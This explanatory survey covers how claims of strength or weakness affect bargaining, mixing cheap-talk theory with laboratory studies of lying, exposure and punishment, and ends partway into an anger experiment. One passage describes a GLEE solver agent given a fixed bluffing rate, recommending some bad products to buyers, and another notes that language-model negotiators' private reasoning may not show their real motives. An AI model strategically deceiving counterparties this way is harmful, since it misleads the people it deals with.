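# Stated Strength and Weakness in Bargaining and Strategic Game Experiments

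## What a claim of strength or weakness does in a bargain

Bargaining is how parties who could gain from a deal settle its terms. Each usually knows things about its own position that the other cannot see, such as how much it could pay, whether it has another offer, or how long it can wait. It can make true or false claims about these things, and economists and psychologists have long run experiments to study the effects of such claims. More recently, computer scientists have run similar experiments with AI agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

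Here, a claim is anything an agent says or shows about its own strength or weakness. "I have another buyer" claims strength, and "I have to sell by Friday" claims weakness. A claim is a misrepresentation if the speaker intends it to give the counterparty (the other side) a false belief, whether through an outright lie, a misleading truth or an omission. The experiments test whether the counterparty then makes different offers, accepts different terms or attacks less often, and whether the claim itself caused the change.

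### A seller who may have another offer

Suppose a buyer values an item at 160. The seller's reservation price, the worst price she would accept, depends on whether somebody else wants the item. With no rival buyer, she would sell for as little as 100. If another buyer has already offered 140, she will not accept less, because that offer is her outside option, which is what she gets if this deal fails. (Negotiation textbooks call it a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.) Whether she has such an offer is her private information, so in game theory terms she has two possible types, weak and strong. The buyer thinks they are equally likely. A deal creates a surplus equal to the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, which is 60 with a weak seller and 20 with a strong one.

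The buyer makes one final offer, which the seller accepts or rejects. These rules resemble the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or cancels it by rejecting it. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) studied lies and threats in that game in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*.

Suppose first that nobody talks, and that a seller accepts any offer that reaches her floor. Only the weak seller accepts an offer of 100, so the buyer gains 60 half of the time, or 30 on average. Both types accept an offer of 140, which gives him a certain gain of 20. So he offers 100, and half of the time he loses a deal from which he could have gained 20.

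Now the seller may speak before the offer. Every strong seller reports her other offer, and a fraction *l* of the weak sellers falsely report one too. Of 100 sellers, 50 make the claim truthfully and 50*l* make it falsely, so the chance *q* that a claim is true is 50/(50 + 50*l*), or 1/(1 + *l*). After hearing the claim, the buyer still earns 20 by offering 140, while an offer of 100 earns him 60(1 − *q*) on average, since only a seller who lied will accept it. Offering 140 earns more when 20 exceeds 60(1 − *q*), which requires *q* above 2/3 and therefore *l* below 1/2. So the buyer does better to offer 140 to everyone who makes the claim, as long as fewer than half of the weak sellers lie.

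Weak sellers have no reason to stay honest. Every strong seller speaks up, so a weak seller who keeps quiet reveals that she is weak. She then gets 100, which leaves her no gain. With a claim that works, she gets 140 and gains 40. So *l* rises past 1/2 towards 1, *q* falls towards 1/2, and the buyer goes back to offering everyone 100. The strong seller's report is still true, but it no longer gets her a higher offer, so she leaves for her other buyer.

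The table shows the averages for several cases. Each party's gain is measured from its reservation price, and the deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

| Case | Chance that a claim is true | Average offer | Deal rate | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody talks | none made | 100 | 50% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No weak seller lies, buyer believes claims | 100% | 120 | 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
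| A quarter of weak sellers lie, buyer believes claims | 80% | 125 | 100% | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| All weak sellers lie, buyer believes claims | 50% | 140 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All weak sellers lie, buyer ignores claims | 50% | 100 | 50% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In this example, a lie that the buyer believes moves money from him to the seller without reducing their combined gain. Some of that gain is lost when buyers stop believing claims of strength, because sellers who really are strong can no longer convince them.

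The same thing happens with the roles reversed. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, give a seller a cost of 0 or 40 and a buyer a value of 100, 50 or 10, with the low value the most common. Without talk, the seller posts a price of 50. They then describe a code that would help both sides on average. Buyers with values of 100 or 10 say "A", buyers with a value of 50 say "B", and the low-cost seller drops her price to 10 after an "A". But a buyer with a value of 50 gains nothing by saying "B", since he then pays what the good is worth to him, and he can expect a gain of 24 by saying "A". He will therefore say "A", and the code fails because the seller will foresee this.

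### What cheap talk can carry

Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because it has no direct effect on payoffs, cannot be checked, and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still convey information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker, Sally, whose employer must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If able workers prefer the demanding job and less able workers prefer the easy one, the employer can believe what Sally says about her ability, because lying would get her the job she doesn't want. If the demanding job pays better and every Sally wants it, the employer learns nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin call a claim "self-signaling" when the speaker wants it to be believed if and only if it is true. Neither seller in the example above can make such a claim, because both want the buyer to think they are strong.

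Between these extremes some information gets through, in a blurred form. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only the interval that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori later found errors in their proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

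A small calculation shows why vagueness helps. Suppose Sally's ability *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the employer guesses the average ability consistent with her words, and she wants that guess to be as close as possible to *t* + *b*, a little above the truth. No precise report is credible, because she would always add *b*. Now suppose she can say only "low" or "high", with the border at *a*. The employer then guesses *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. If Sally's ability is exactly *a*, she must find the two guesses equally good, so *a* + *b* is halfway between them, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With *b* = 0.1, the border is 0.3 and the guesses are 0.15 and 0.65. If her ability is 0.2, she would like the employer to guess 0.3, but 0.65 is further from that than 0.15 is, so she truthfully says "low". Once *b* reaches 1/4, there is no such border, and her choice of word tells the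 employer nothing.

In theory, talk can generally convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that when interests are directly opposed, the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which the sender's words have no connection with the facts and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is always a possible equilibrium, even when talk could convey something. Crawford found a small amount of evidence on whether closer interests make talk more informative, including an experiment by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji that gave the theory some support.

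The parties to a bargain disagree about the price, but both lose if a worthwhile deal fails. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) argued that talk can therefore change the outcome. Its effect depends on the procedure. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that when one seller and one buyer trade a single good, and the seller posts a price after the talking, any equilibrium with talk has a counterpart in which every message is uninformative and each type earns the same as before. The proof covers any finite number of messages and rounds, but only when the seller sets the price this way. Talk regains its value when there are several goods, several units, repeated play, or a fact on the seller's side that changes what the good is worth to the buyer. A claim about taste can then be credible where a bare claim about strength would not be. In their car showroom example,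 a buyer who says which colour he prefers before he learns the colour of the only car in stock raises the dealer's average profit from $8 to $9 and his own average gain from $0.50 to $2.

In online sales, a round list price seems to work as a signal because it brings the seller lower offers. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that sellers use round numbers to show buyers they will cut the price to sell faster, and that patient sellers avoid them because they would rather wait than take lower offers. The data are market records in which sellers chose their own list prices, so the pattern fits this theory but does not rule out other differences between sellers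 who picked round numbers and those who did not.

### Signals that cost something, and lies that hurt

A costly signal, unlike talk, is an action that reveals a party's type because another type would lose too much by copying it. The standard example, from Michael Spence, is a hard course of education that only able workers find worth taking. For the seller, the natural costly signal is to refuse an offer. Suppose the buyer opens with 120, and a refusal brings a better offer of 140 only some of the time and otherwise ends the talks. A strong seller loses nothing by refusing, since 120 is below her floor. A weak seller gives up a sure gain of 20 for a chance of gaining 40, so she will not imitate the strong seller if the better offer comes less than half of the time. The buyer can then infer strength from a refusal, but could not infer it from the words "I have another offer."

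Proof works differently from a claim. If a strong seller can show a rival's written offer and nobody can forge one, she shows it, so the buyer can infer that a seller who shows nothing is weak. The bargaining game in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) lets a player reveal coarser evidence, a two-valued signal of its outside offer.

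Plain words can also work like a costly signal if lying is unpleasant. Suppose each weak seller would need some amount of money to make up for the discomfort of lying, and this amount varies between sellers. She lies only if she expects to gain more than that. If more than half of the weak sellers would need over 40, the most a lie can gain them, then fewer than half lie, and the buyer pays 140 on every claim. Milder aversion still restores part of the effect. If the median amount is 20, the buyer can settle into raising his offer after half of the claims he hears. A lie then gains 20 on average, so half of the weak sellers lie. At *l* = 1/2, the buyer earns the same from offering 100 as from offering 140, so he has no reason to change.

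Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a continuous range of types, with a cost of lying that grows with the size of the lie. Besides conscience, he names penalties after an audit and the work of falsifying records as sources of this cost. Almost everyone in the model exaggerates, and the listener expects this and discounts every statement, so a speaker who told the truth would look worse than she is. Low types still reveal themselves through what they say, while the highest types cluster on the strongest messages. Statements come close to the truth as the cost rises, and both the exaggeration and the clustering become extreme as it approaches zero.

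People who dislike lying may dislike saying something false, or they may dislike leaving somebody with a false belief. A seller with only the first scruple will not invent an offer but will readily say that the item "has had a lot of interest". *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) cites a 2008 experiment by Vanberg whose results fit the first scruple better. The same paper describes a setting in which lying aversion hinders communication, because the sender must obscure part of the truth to be informative. In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), however, lying costs can increase communication, to the point where speaker and listener may both prefer that lying be costly. So an aversion to lying makes the seller's claim credible in the worked example, but it need not improve every kind of conversation.

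Sellers might also try to keep their lies rare. If they could bind themselves to an *l* just under 1/2, the buyer would still pay 140 and a weak seller would gain almost 20 on average, whereas she gains nothing if all weak sellers lie. But a seller cannot commit to this in a one-off sale. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games that language models play in words, includes a persuasion game with the same problem. A seller who knows a product's quality advises a buyer who does not, and because she cannot commit herself, theory predicts that her advice will carry no information. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) still gives its agent a fixed bluffing rate for the game, *q*\* = *p*(*v* − price)/[(1 − *p*)(price − *u*)], where *p* is the chance of a good product, *v* is what a good one is worth to the buyer and *u* is what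 a bad one is worth. If half of the products are good, the values are 140 and 60 and the price is 120, the agent recommends a third of the bad products, and a buyer who always follows the advice breaks even on average. This policy works only if the buyer expects the seller to stick to it, an expectation that earlier rounds can create but a single sale cannot.

### Why weakness can pay as well as strength

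A claim of strength usually raises the speaker's share because it moves the point at which the counterparty expects her to walk away. A buyer who believes in the rival offer, for example, has to pay 140 or lose the item. The effect of claiming weakness depends on the kind of weakness. Pleading poverty works like a claim of strength, because a seller who believes the buyer can't pay more must cut the price or lose the sale. This is how the buyer with a value of 50 profited by passing for one with a value of 10. A buyer who says he is desperate is instead claiming a bad outside option, and a counterparty who cares only about money should charge him more. He can still come out ahead if the counterparty pities him or thinks need should count in a fair division. There is some evidence that fairness arguments influence bargainers. Crawford reports that in Alvin Roth's experiments, free conversation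 drew bargainers towards the one or two fairness norms that their shared information let them apply, and otherwise served mainly for strategic disclosure of private facts relevant to those norms. Pity and greed therefore predict opposite reactions to a plea of desperation, and we cannot tell from theory alone which will prevail.

### Isolating the effect of the statement

The basic experiment varies the claim, holds the speaker's true situation and offers fixed, and measures how the counterparty responds. The situation is held fixed because strong sellers mention other offers more often than weak ones and also refuse more low bids, so comparing sellers who mention other offers with those who don't would attribute the effect of the refusals to the words. The speaker's offers are held fixed because a seller who claims another offer may also ask for more, and a high demand can raise the buyer's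 counteroffer regardless of the reason given.

In the standard laboratory design, the experimenter assigns each player a private value, announces the rules to everyone, and pays players according to their gains. The experimenter knows these values and can easily spot a false claim. Crawford describes two further precautions. Experimenters pair players anonymously, and usually at random, so that the prospect of meeting again does not affect how they bargain. When testing for equilibrium, they also look at the last rounds, when behaviour has had time to settle. Later rounds matter for studying lies because a player may need several rounds to discover that a false claim works, and the other player may need several more to stop believing it.

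In free conversation, players write or say whatever they like. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, had players talk before bargaining, with a private price limit on each side. Pairs who could talk captured more of the available gains than equilibrium theory allows, especially face to face, and many used the talk to settle on a single price that reflected both valuations. Farrell and Rabin took early results of this kind as a sign that some people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. If the experimenter decides at random which pairs may talk, the experiment can show that the opportunity to talk changes outcomes, but not which statements changed them, because the speakers chose their own claims and offers.

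Free conversation between AI agents has the same weakness, though it leaves a fuller record. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the buyer's instructions assign it a private demand type, either high or low. At every turn, the buyer must write a public message to the seller and a separate passage of private reasoning. An experimenter can catch many false claims by comparing the two, but the private passage is not guaranteed to show why the model acted as it did.

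A persona prompt tells a language model what character or manner to adopt, such as that of a desperate seller. The experimenter can assign personas at random without changing the true values, so any difference in results comes from the prompt. But one sentence of instruction may change the model's opening price, the speed of its concessions, its readiness to walk away and its vocabulary, and the design measures only the combined effect. If a "desperate" seller earns more, the counterparty may have responded to the desperation, or merely to a higher asking price because the model took the role as a reason to bargain harder.

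A scripted counterpart comes closest to the ideal comparison. The experimenter fixes all of the counterpart's offers in advance and changes only what it says about itself. If participants are randomly assigned to read either "I have another buyer" or a neutral line, and the first group concedes more, the words caused the difference. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* suggests a version for AI agents, because it uses a solver to set the numbers and a language model to write the messages. Its negotiation prices follow *r* + (1 − *t*^(1/β))(*a* − *r*), where *r* is the agent's reservation price, *a* is its opening demand, *t* is the share of the available time that has passed, and β determines how early it concedes. Halfway through the available time, a seller with a floor of 100 who opens at 160 asks for 145 if β is 1/2 and about 118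 if β is 2. An experimenter who fixed those quantities could replace a confident message with a pleading one without changing any price.

Scripts also have drawbacks. A scripted speaker answers badly when somebody asks who the other buyer is. The script also fixes how often the claim appears and whether it is true, while participants judge the claim by what they expect from people in general. In the worked example, the experiment records the buyer's reaction at whatever *l* he starts with. If speakers who were free to choose would lie more often than he expects, the effect could fade within a few rounds. Free conversation is better at showing whether a claim still has an effect once speakers can abuse it, so the two designs complement each other.

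### What experimenters measure

The most direct measures of a claim's effect are the offer the counterparty makes after hearing it and whether the counterparty accepts the speaker's own offers. Both affect the deal rate. A claim of strength can raise the average price among completed deals and still leave speakers poorer if it drives off enough counterparties, so figures for the speaker's share of the surplus should include failed negotiations, counted as zero. In the table above, the total surplus is 40 both when no weak seller lies and when all of them lie and the buyer believes them, but the buyer gains twice as much in the honest case. Reporting only efficiency would therefore hide the buyer's loss from the lying.

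Honesty is the share of claims that match the private facts the experimenter assigned. Outright lies are easy to count, but identifying omissions and misleading truths requires a judgement about what the speaker wanted the listener to think. Belief must be measured separately, usually by asking the counterparty how likely the claim is to be true, because an unchanged offer can have more than one explanation. In the worked example, a buyer whose estimate rises from 50 to 60 per cent after hearing the claim still does best to offer 100, and a buyer who is certain that the seller is weak makes the same offer.

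A one-off bargain cannot show later retaliation. To observe it, the experimenter has to let the counterparty discover the truth and then give it another move, such as a new round with the same partner or a chance to reject a deal at its own expense. Otherwise, a lie that earns the seller 40 today counts as a clear profit, even if the buyer would have refused to deal with her again.

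## People who lie about their money or their alternatives

To see how people react to an exposed lie, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, had 110 anonymous pairs of business students play four ultimatum games over a computer network. The proposer divided $27, then $47, $25 and $13. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a small outside option, worth $2, $3, $5 and $1 in the four rounds. The responder could send one written message before each offer, and the proposer could attach a message to the offer.

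The proposer always knew the sum, and the responder always knew her outside option. A player who had not been told the other's figure knew only its range, which was $10 to $50 for the sum and $1 to $8 for the outside option. The experimenters disclosed each figure from the start, after rounds 2 and 4, or never. They varied the two disclosures separately, which made nine conditions, and told both players who knew what.

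A responder with $2 could therefore write that she had $7, and a proposer with $47 could write that he had $20. The players expected only two games. After the second game, a die roll decided which of the two would count for money. The experimenters then disclosed the secrets in the relevant conditions, and the players rated each other on a questionnaire. Afterward, the experimenter said there was time for two more games with the same partner.

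A selfish proposer who knows the outside option should offer slightly more than it. If he only thinks that every amount up to $8 is equally likely, an offer of *Y* beats the outside option with probability *Y*/8, so from a sum *P* he expects to earn (*P* − *Y*)*Y*/8. This is highest at *Y* = *P*/2, but he never needs to offer more than $8, so he should offer $8 in the first three rounds and $6.50 in the last. On average across all conditions, real proposers were much more generous.

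| Round | Sum | Outside option | Selfish offer if the option is hidden | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27 | $2 | $8.00 | $11.22 | 87% |
| 2 | $47 | $3 | $8.00 | $19.04 | 95% |
| 3 | $25 | $5 | $8.00 | $11.53 | 77% |
| 4 | $13 | $1 | $6.50 | $6.57 | 89% |

### Who lied, and what secrecy was worth

Boles and colleagues separated outright lies, such as a false figure for the sum, from vaguer deception, such as calling an offer fair when it was far below half. Proposers deceived their partners on 60 of 440 occasions and responders on 61, or about 14 per cent each. Proposers told more outright lies, 48 to the responders' 23. They also had more to hide, because a responder's outside option could never exceed $8.

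These rates include pairs in which the listener already knew the truth. Among the 74 proposers whose partners did not know the sum, 25 (about a third) used deception at least once in the first two rounds. Deception depended far more on whether players had a secret than on whether it would later be disclosed. On a scale from 0 (honest) to 2 (an outright lie), proposers averaged 0.43 when the sum stayed secret throughout, 0.33 when the experimenters disclosed it later, and 0.07 when the responder knew it from the start. Responders averaged 0.26, 0.25 and 0.06.

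Bargainers also gained from secrecy without lying. Proposers offered 41.2 per cent of the sum on average when they knew the responder's outside option, 44.4 per cent when they learned it only later, and 46.6 per cent when they never learned it. A responder with a poor outside option therefore did better when the proposer didn't know it. In the $47 round, proposers offered 44.9 per cent to responders who knew the sum and between 38 and 39 per cent to those who didn't, a difference of about $3. But responders' knowledge of the sum had no significant effect on offers over the four rounds together.

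It is harder to say whether the lies themselves brought in extra money. Offers tended to be smaller in pairs where the responder lied more (a correlation of −0.22), whereas successful bluffs would have raised them. Perhaps the bluffs annoyed proposers or failed to convince them, or perhaps low offers in early rounds drove responders to lie in later ones. The correlation uses averages over all four rounds, so it cannot show whether the lies or the low offers came first.

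### After the lie came out

The comparison for exposure is better because the experimenters decided which proposers' secrets to disclose. The table shows how often responders who did not know the sum in rounds 1 and 2 accepted the offer in round 3.

| | Proposer had deceived in rounds 1 or 2 | Proposer had not |
|---|---|---|
| Sum never disclosed | 79% of 14 pairs | 82% of 19 pairs |
| Sum disclosed after round 2 | 36% of 11 pairs | 77% of 30 pairs |

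Exposed liars offered more of the $25 on average (50 per cent) than liars whose lies stayed hidden (45 per cent). A responder who rejected an even split received an outside option of $5 instead of $12.50, so she gave up $7.50 to deprive her partner of $12.50. Responders who had learned of a lie earned $6.45 in round 3, compared with $11.05 for those whose partners' lies stayed hidden. Based on the average offers and acceptance rates, an exposed liar could expect to earn about $4.50 from the round and an undetected one about $10.80.

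The groups are small. Only 4 of the 11 exposed liars got their offer accepted, and three more acceptances would have raised the rate from 36 to 64 per cent. The test of whether disclosure hurt liars more than honest proposers gave *p* = 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction of the difference is clear enough, but its size could easily be quite different in another sample.

Proposers reacted much less. From round 2 to round 3, exposed liars raised their offers by 20 per cent and undetected liars by 10 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Because there were so few liars, this is only weak evidence that exposure had no effect on them. Liars apologised only seven times in the last two rounds, five of them after exposure. Only about a fifth of responders expressed doubts about the proposer's honesty in round 3, whether or not they had learned of a lie.

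### Why empty words changed offers

Rational players who cared only about money would have ignored most of this talk. A responder may threaten to refuse anything below $20, but with an outside option of $3 she would still gain by accepting $10. She may claim that her outside option is $7, but a responder with $1 could make the same claim. The proposer's lie about the sum should not matter to her in a single game, because she only has to compare his offer with her outside option.

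Croson and colleagues tested these predictions in an ultimatum game with private information on both sides, in which lies could be revealed and the victim could punish the liar. They found that lies about private information changed both offers and responses, as did threats that the speaker would have no financial reason to carry out. Both had short-term and long-term effects. This contradicts the standard prediction for cheap talk, at least for players who care only about their own earnings.

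Lying about the sum makes sense as a tactic when responders care about fairness. Ten dollars is half of $20 but only about a fifth of $47, so a responder who dislikes unfair splits needs to know the total to judge the offer. In the experiment by Boles and colleagues, responders who knew the sum made stronger threats and more often asked for a specific amount. Their outside options were no better than other responders', so knowing the sum can only have helped them judge what they were owed.

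A threat can be informative for a similar reason. Some responders reject profitable offers. In round 1, the average rejected offer was $11.28, when rejection paid $2. If the people who reject such offers are also more inclined to threaten, a proposer is right to take a threat seriously, even though carrying it out would cost the responder money. Boles and colleagues found slightly fewer acceptances in pairs where the responder threatened more (a correlation of −0.16). They found almost no correlation between threats and the size of offers, but responders may threaten mainly proposers who make low offers, which would hide any increase that the threats produced.

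The talk may also have worked because enough of it was true. In the seller example in the previous section, a buyer should act on a claim of another offer as long as more than two thirds of such claims are true. We cannot tell from the 14 per cent deception rate whether enough of the claims here were true, since a message could be a plea or a demand that made no claim. Responders seem to have been partly able to tell when proposers were lying. Their doubts were clearly correlated with proposers' lies (0.41), and on a nine-point scale they rated deceptive proposers 4.83 for telling the truth, against 6.10 for the rest. Some of those ratings come from pairs in which the lie had come to light, so they overstate how much people could detect from the messages alone.

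### Punishment or a plan for the next round

A responder who rejects an exposed liar's offer may simply want to hurt him. But if she expects to meet him again, she may also be trying to get a better offer next time. Boles and colleagues doubted this second explanation because players did not learn their role until just before each game, and because responders who rejected in round 3 earned less on average in round 4 ($5.85) than those who accepted ($6.12). But responders could still have tried this strategy, even though it would have failed.

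Brandts and Charness (2003), in *Truth or Consequences*, pointed out this weakness and removed it by never pairing the same two people twice. The sender first made a non-binding announcement of which move he would choose, the generous one or the selfish one. He then chose his move at the same time as the receiver chose whether to join in or opt out. If she opted out, each got 2 units, at $1.50 per unit. If she joined in, the generous move gave him 6 and her 9, and the selfish move gave him 12 and her 3. After a selfish move, she could cut both payoffs to 2, which cost her 1 unit and him 10.

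A receiver facing the selfish outcome had the same options whether the sender had promised generosity or announced the selfish move. If receivers cared only about the final division of money, they would punish equally in both cases. Senders chose their announcements without knowing who would receive them, so there is no reason to think that naturally vindictive receivers got more of the false ones.

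Brandts and Charness ran two versions of the game, with 212 participants in all. In one, the receiver decided in advance how she would respond to each possible move, and in the other she saw the sender's move first. The table gives the share of receivers who punished a selfish move.

| | After a false promise of generosity | After an honest announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver decides in advance | 28% (19 of 69) | 12% (5 of 40) |
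| Receiver sees the move first | 56% (9 of 16) | 27% (6 of 22) |

Lying roughly doubled the rate of punishment in both versions, and the difference is significant in the combined data (*p* = 0.04). Nearly all receivers joined in regardless of which announcement they got, so the false promise had not lured them into a worse position, and punishing the liar could not earn them anything later. At least some people will therefore pay to punish a liar without expecting any future gain, which is also a plausible explanation for the rejections in round 3.

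Senders who intended to be selfish also earned less on average if they lied about it than if they admitted it. When receivers decided in advance, those who lied averaged 8.86 units and those who admitted it averaged 10.36. When receivers saw the sender's move first, the averages were 6.38 and 8.69. Each participant played once in each role, and only 11 per cent of those who had lied as senders punished a lie as receivers, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

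The receivers' reason for punishing is less certain. Somebody who was promised 9 units and gets 3 may be angry about the lie, or may just be more disappointed than somebody who expected 3 all along. Brandts and Charness suggest that disappointment could be part of the explanation. An experimenter could separate the two by having a computer alter some of the announcements, so that a receiver sometimes expected 9 even though nobody had lied to her. The lies in Brandts and Charness's experiment were also about what the sender was going to do, while those in the ultimatum games were about money the proposer already had.

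### A company seller whose secret may leak

People do not always punish liars, even when they catch them. Di Cagno, Güth and colleagues (2022), in *Who Cares When Value (Mis)reporting May Be Found Out?*, adapted a classic game in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth *v*, a number from 5 to 95, to the buyer and *qv* to the seller, where *q* is either 0.25 or 0.55. The seller states a value for *v*, which may be false. The buyer then has a 10 or 40 per cent chance of learning the true value before offering a price, which the seller accepts or rejects. Both know *q* and this probability. A seller who overstates *v* also overstates the lowest price she would accept, which is *qv*.

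If there is no leak and the buyer doesn't trust the seller's words, any price *p* he offers attracts only sellers whose companies are worth less than *p*/*q*. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those companies are worth *p*/(2*q*) on average, which exceeds *p* only if *q* is below one half. With *q* at 0.25, an offer of 20 buys companies worth up to 80, or 40 on average, for an average gain of 20. With *q* at 0.55, an offer of 33 buys companies worth up to 60, or 30 on average, so the buyer loses 3 on average. He should then offer nothing, and the two sides miss a trade that would have benefited both.

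The 102 participants played 16 rounds and changed partners at random. Sellers misstated the company's value 85.5 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the false statements overstated it, and the rest understated it, most often when the company was valuable. Di Cagno and colleagues suggest that some sellers wanted to appear modest, or feared that a high figure would scare the buyer away.

Raising the chance of a leak from 10 to 40 per cent hardly made sellers more truthful, but it shifted the average misstatement downwards by about 10 points, partly because more sellers understated. A higher risk of exposure may be needed to make people honest. In *Lying about the price?*, Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal (2014) had proposers send messages, which could be false, about offers that responders could not always observe. Di Cagno and colleagues report that proposers in that experiment lied less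 when the chance of detection was 50 per cent than when it was zero. They also report that a 25 per cent chance in another experiment did not stop proposers from understating the sum.

Exaggeration seems to have worked on buyers who received no leak. Each extra point in the stated value was associated with a price about a third of a point higher, after adjusting for the buyer's previous offer and his recent experience. Exaggerating sellers received an average offer of 32.2, almost the same as the 33.2 for honest sellers, even though the exaggerators' companies were mostly of low or middling value. Since sellers made no offers, a tough opening price cannot explain the effect. However, the estimate does not adjust for *q*, which both sides could see and which also influenced how much sellers exaggerated.

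Buyers who learned the truth based their offers on the true value instead. They offered 27.5 on average after catching a lie and 32.3 after finding that the seller had been honest, largely because exaggerators tended to own less valuable companies. After adjusting for true value, the penalty for lying was about 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. After dealing with a seller who had claimed at least double the true value, some buyers were more suspicious of the next seller and cut their offer by 3 to 5 points.

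Several differences from the ultimatum games could explain why these buyers were so forgiving. A buyer who caught the lie before making his offer had not yet lost anything, and he could protect himself by paying less. To punish the seller, he would have had to offer less than he otherwise thought best and risk losing a profitable purchase. Lying was also so common that he may not have taken it as an insult. Brandts and Charness also raise the possibility that people don't react strongly to lies they expect. None of these experiments varied only the frequency of lying or only the timing of exposure, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

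Leaks did help the two sides trade. Sellers accepted 80.5 per cent of offers when the buyer knew the true value and 73.3 per cent when he didn't. Because each company was worth more to the buyer than to the seller, the higher deal rate also raised the total gain.

### Asking a direct question

*Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two negotiation studies of whether a buyer can reduce deception by asking direct questions. In the first, with 80 participants, both direct questions and a sense of solidarity between the parties reduced deception. The second, with 74 pairs, separated lies of omission from outright lies. Direct questions were particularly effective against omissions, but they may have made outright lies more common.

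Both effects have the same cause. If a buyer doesn't ask about a fault, a seller who knows about it can deceive him by saying nothing. Once he asks, she has to admit the fault, dodge the question or lie. Suppose that of ten sellers with a fault to hide, four mention it unprompted and six keep quiet, but when all ten are asked directly, seven admit it and three deny it. Asking then reduces the number of deceived buyers from six to three and raises the number of outright lies from none to three. So a rise in outright lies doesn't mean that asking is a mistake, although a buyer who gets a false denial may be worse off than one who never asked, because the denial reassures him.

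Deception could also hurt the deceivers in these negotiations. Boles and colleagues cite Schweitzer and Croson's work and an earlier experiment by Roth and Murnighan as evidence that inexperienced negotiators deceive badly. In both, attempts at deception led to more failed negotiations rather than better terms for the deceiver, even though any agreement would have paid well.

Schweitzer and Croson advised negotiators to ask more direct questions. In *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) found that people disclosed more undesirable information when a question presumed a problem than when it presumed that all was well or asked in general terms. A used-car buyer, for instance, might ask "What trouble has the gearbox given you?" instead of "The gearbox is fine, isn't it?" One of their studies tested this in face-to-face job recruitment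 meetings. Another found that the effect arose because the question made the asker seem assertive and well informed. Lying is riskier when the other person seems to know the answer already. But assertive questions about uncommon behaviour also made people think worse of the asker, which matters if the two sides have to work together afterwards.

### Pretending to give something up

Some negotiators misrepresent what they want. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied negotiations over several issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Suppose an employer and a recruit would both prefer her to work in the London office, but neither knows that the other does. The recruit says she had hoped for Paris. Pretending to be reluctant, she agrees to London in return for £2,000 more in salary, so the employer pays her extra to work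 where she already wanted to.

The trick is an indirect claim of strength. The recruit pretends that accepting London is a concession, so that she appears to need a higher salary in return. If the lie succeeds, both sides still get the office they wanted, and £2,000 moves from the employer to the recruit. The lie can also backfire without being discovered, because an obliging employer may let her have Paris, which leaves both worse off.

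Participants misrepresented their preference on the shared issue in 28 per cent of their negotiations. O'Connor and Carnevale found that some misstated what they wanted. Others concealed it when the counterparty made an offer that suited them, and so let the counterparty think it was making a concession. Concealment doesn't require a false statement or any planning.

Negotiators who used the strategy did well, and their ambition predicted their results better than how accurately they read the counterparty's interests. It is therefore hard to credit the strategy with all of the gain, because participants chose whether to use it, and ambitious negotiators may also have asked for more on every other issue.

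## People who show anger, need or lack of power

Negotiators can also claim strength or weakness by showing emotion. Anger suggests that a negotiator is close to walking out, while disappointment suggests that they have received less than they needed or hoped for. In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) measured how people respond to an opponent's anger. They scripted the opponent's behavior so that angry opponents did not also demand more than others.

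### An angry buyer with programmed offers

Van Kleef's doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes the three experiments in full. In the first, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam sat in separate cubicles and believed they were bargaining by computer with another student, but a program made all of the other side's offers.

Each participant was selling a batch of mobile phones and negotiated the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. Sellers had a chart showing how many points each outcome was worth to them, but could not see the buyer's chart. A price of $150 earned the seller 400 points and $110 earned none, while the best terms on all three issues earned 760. Sellers exchanged their points for tickets in a lottery for about $40, but only those who reached an agreement could enter, so holding out was risky.

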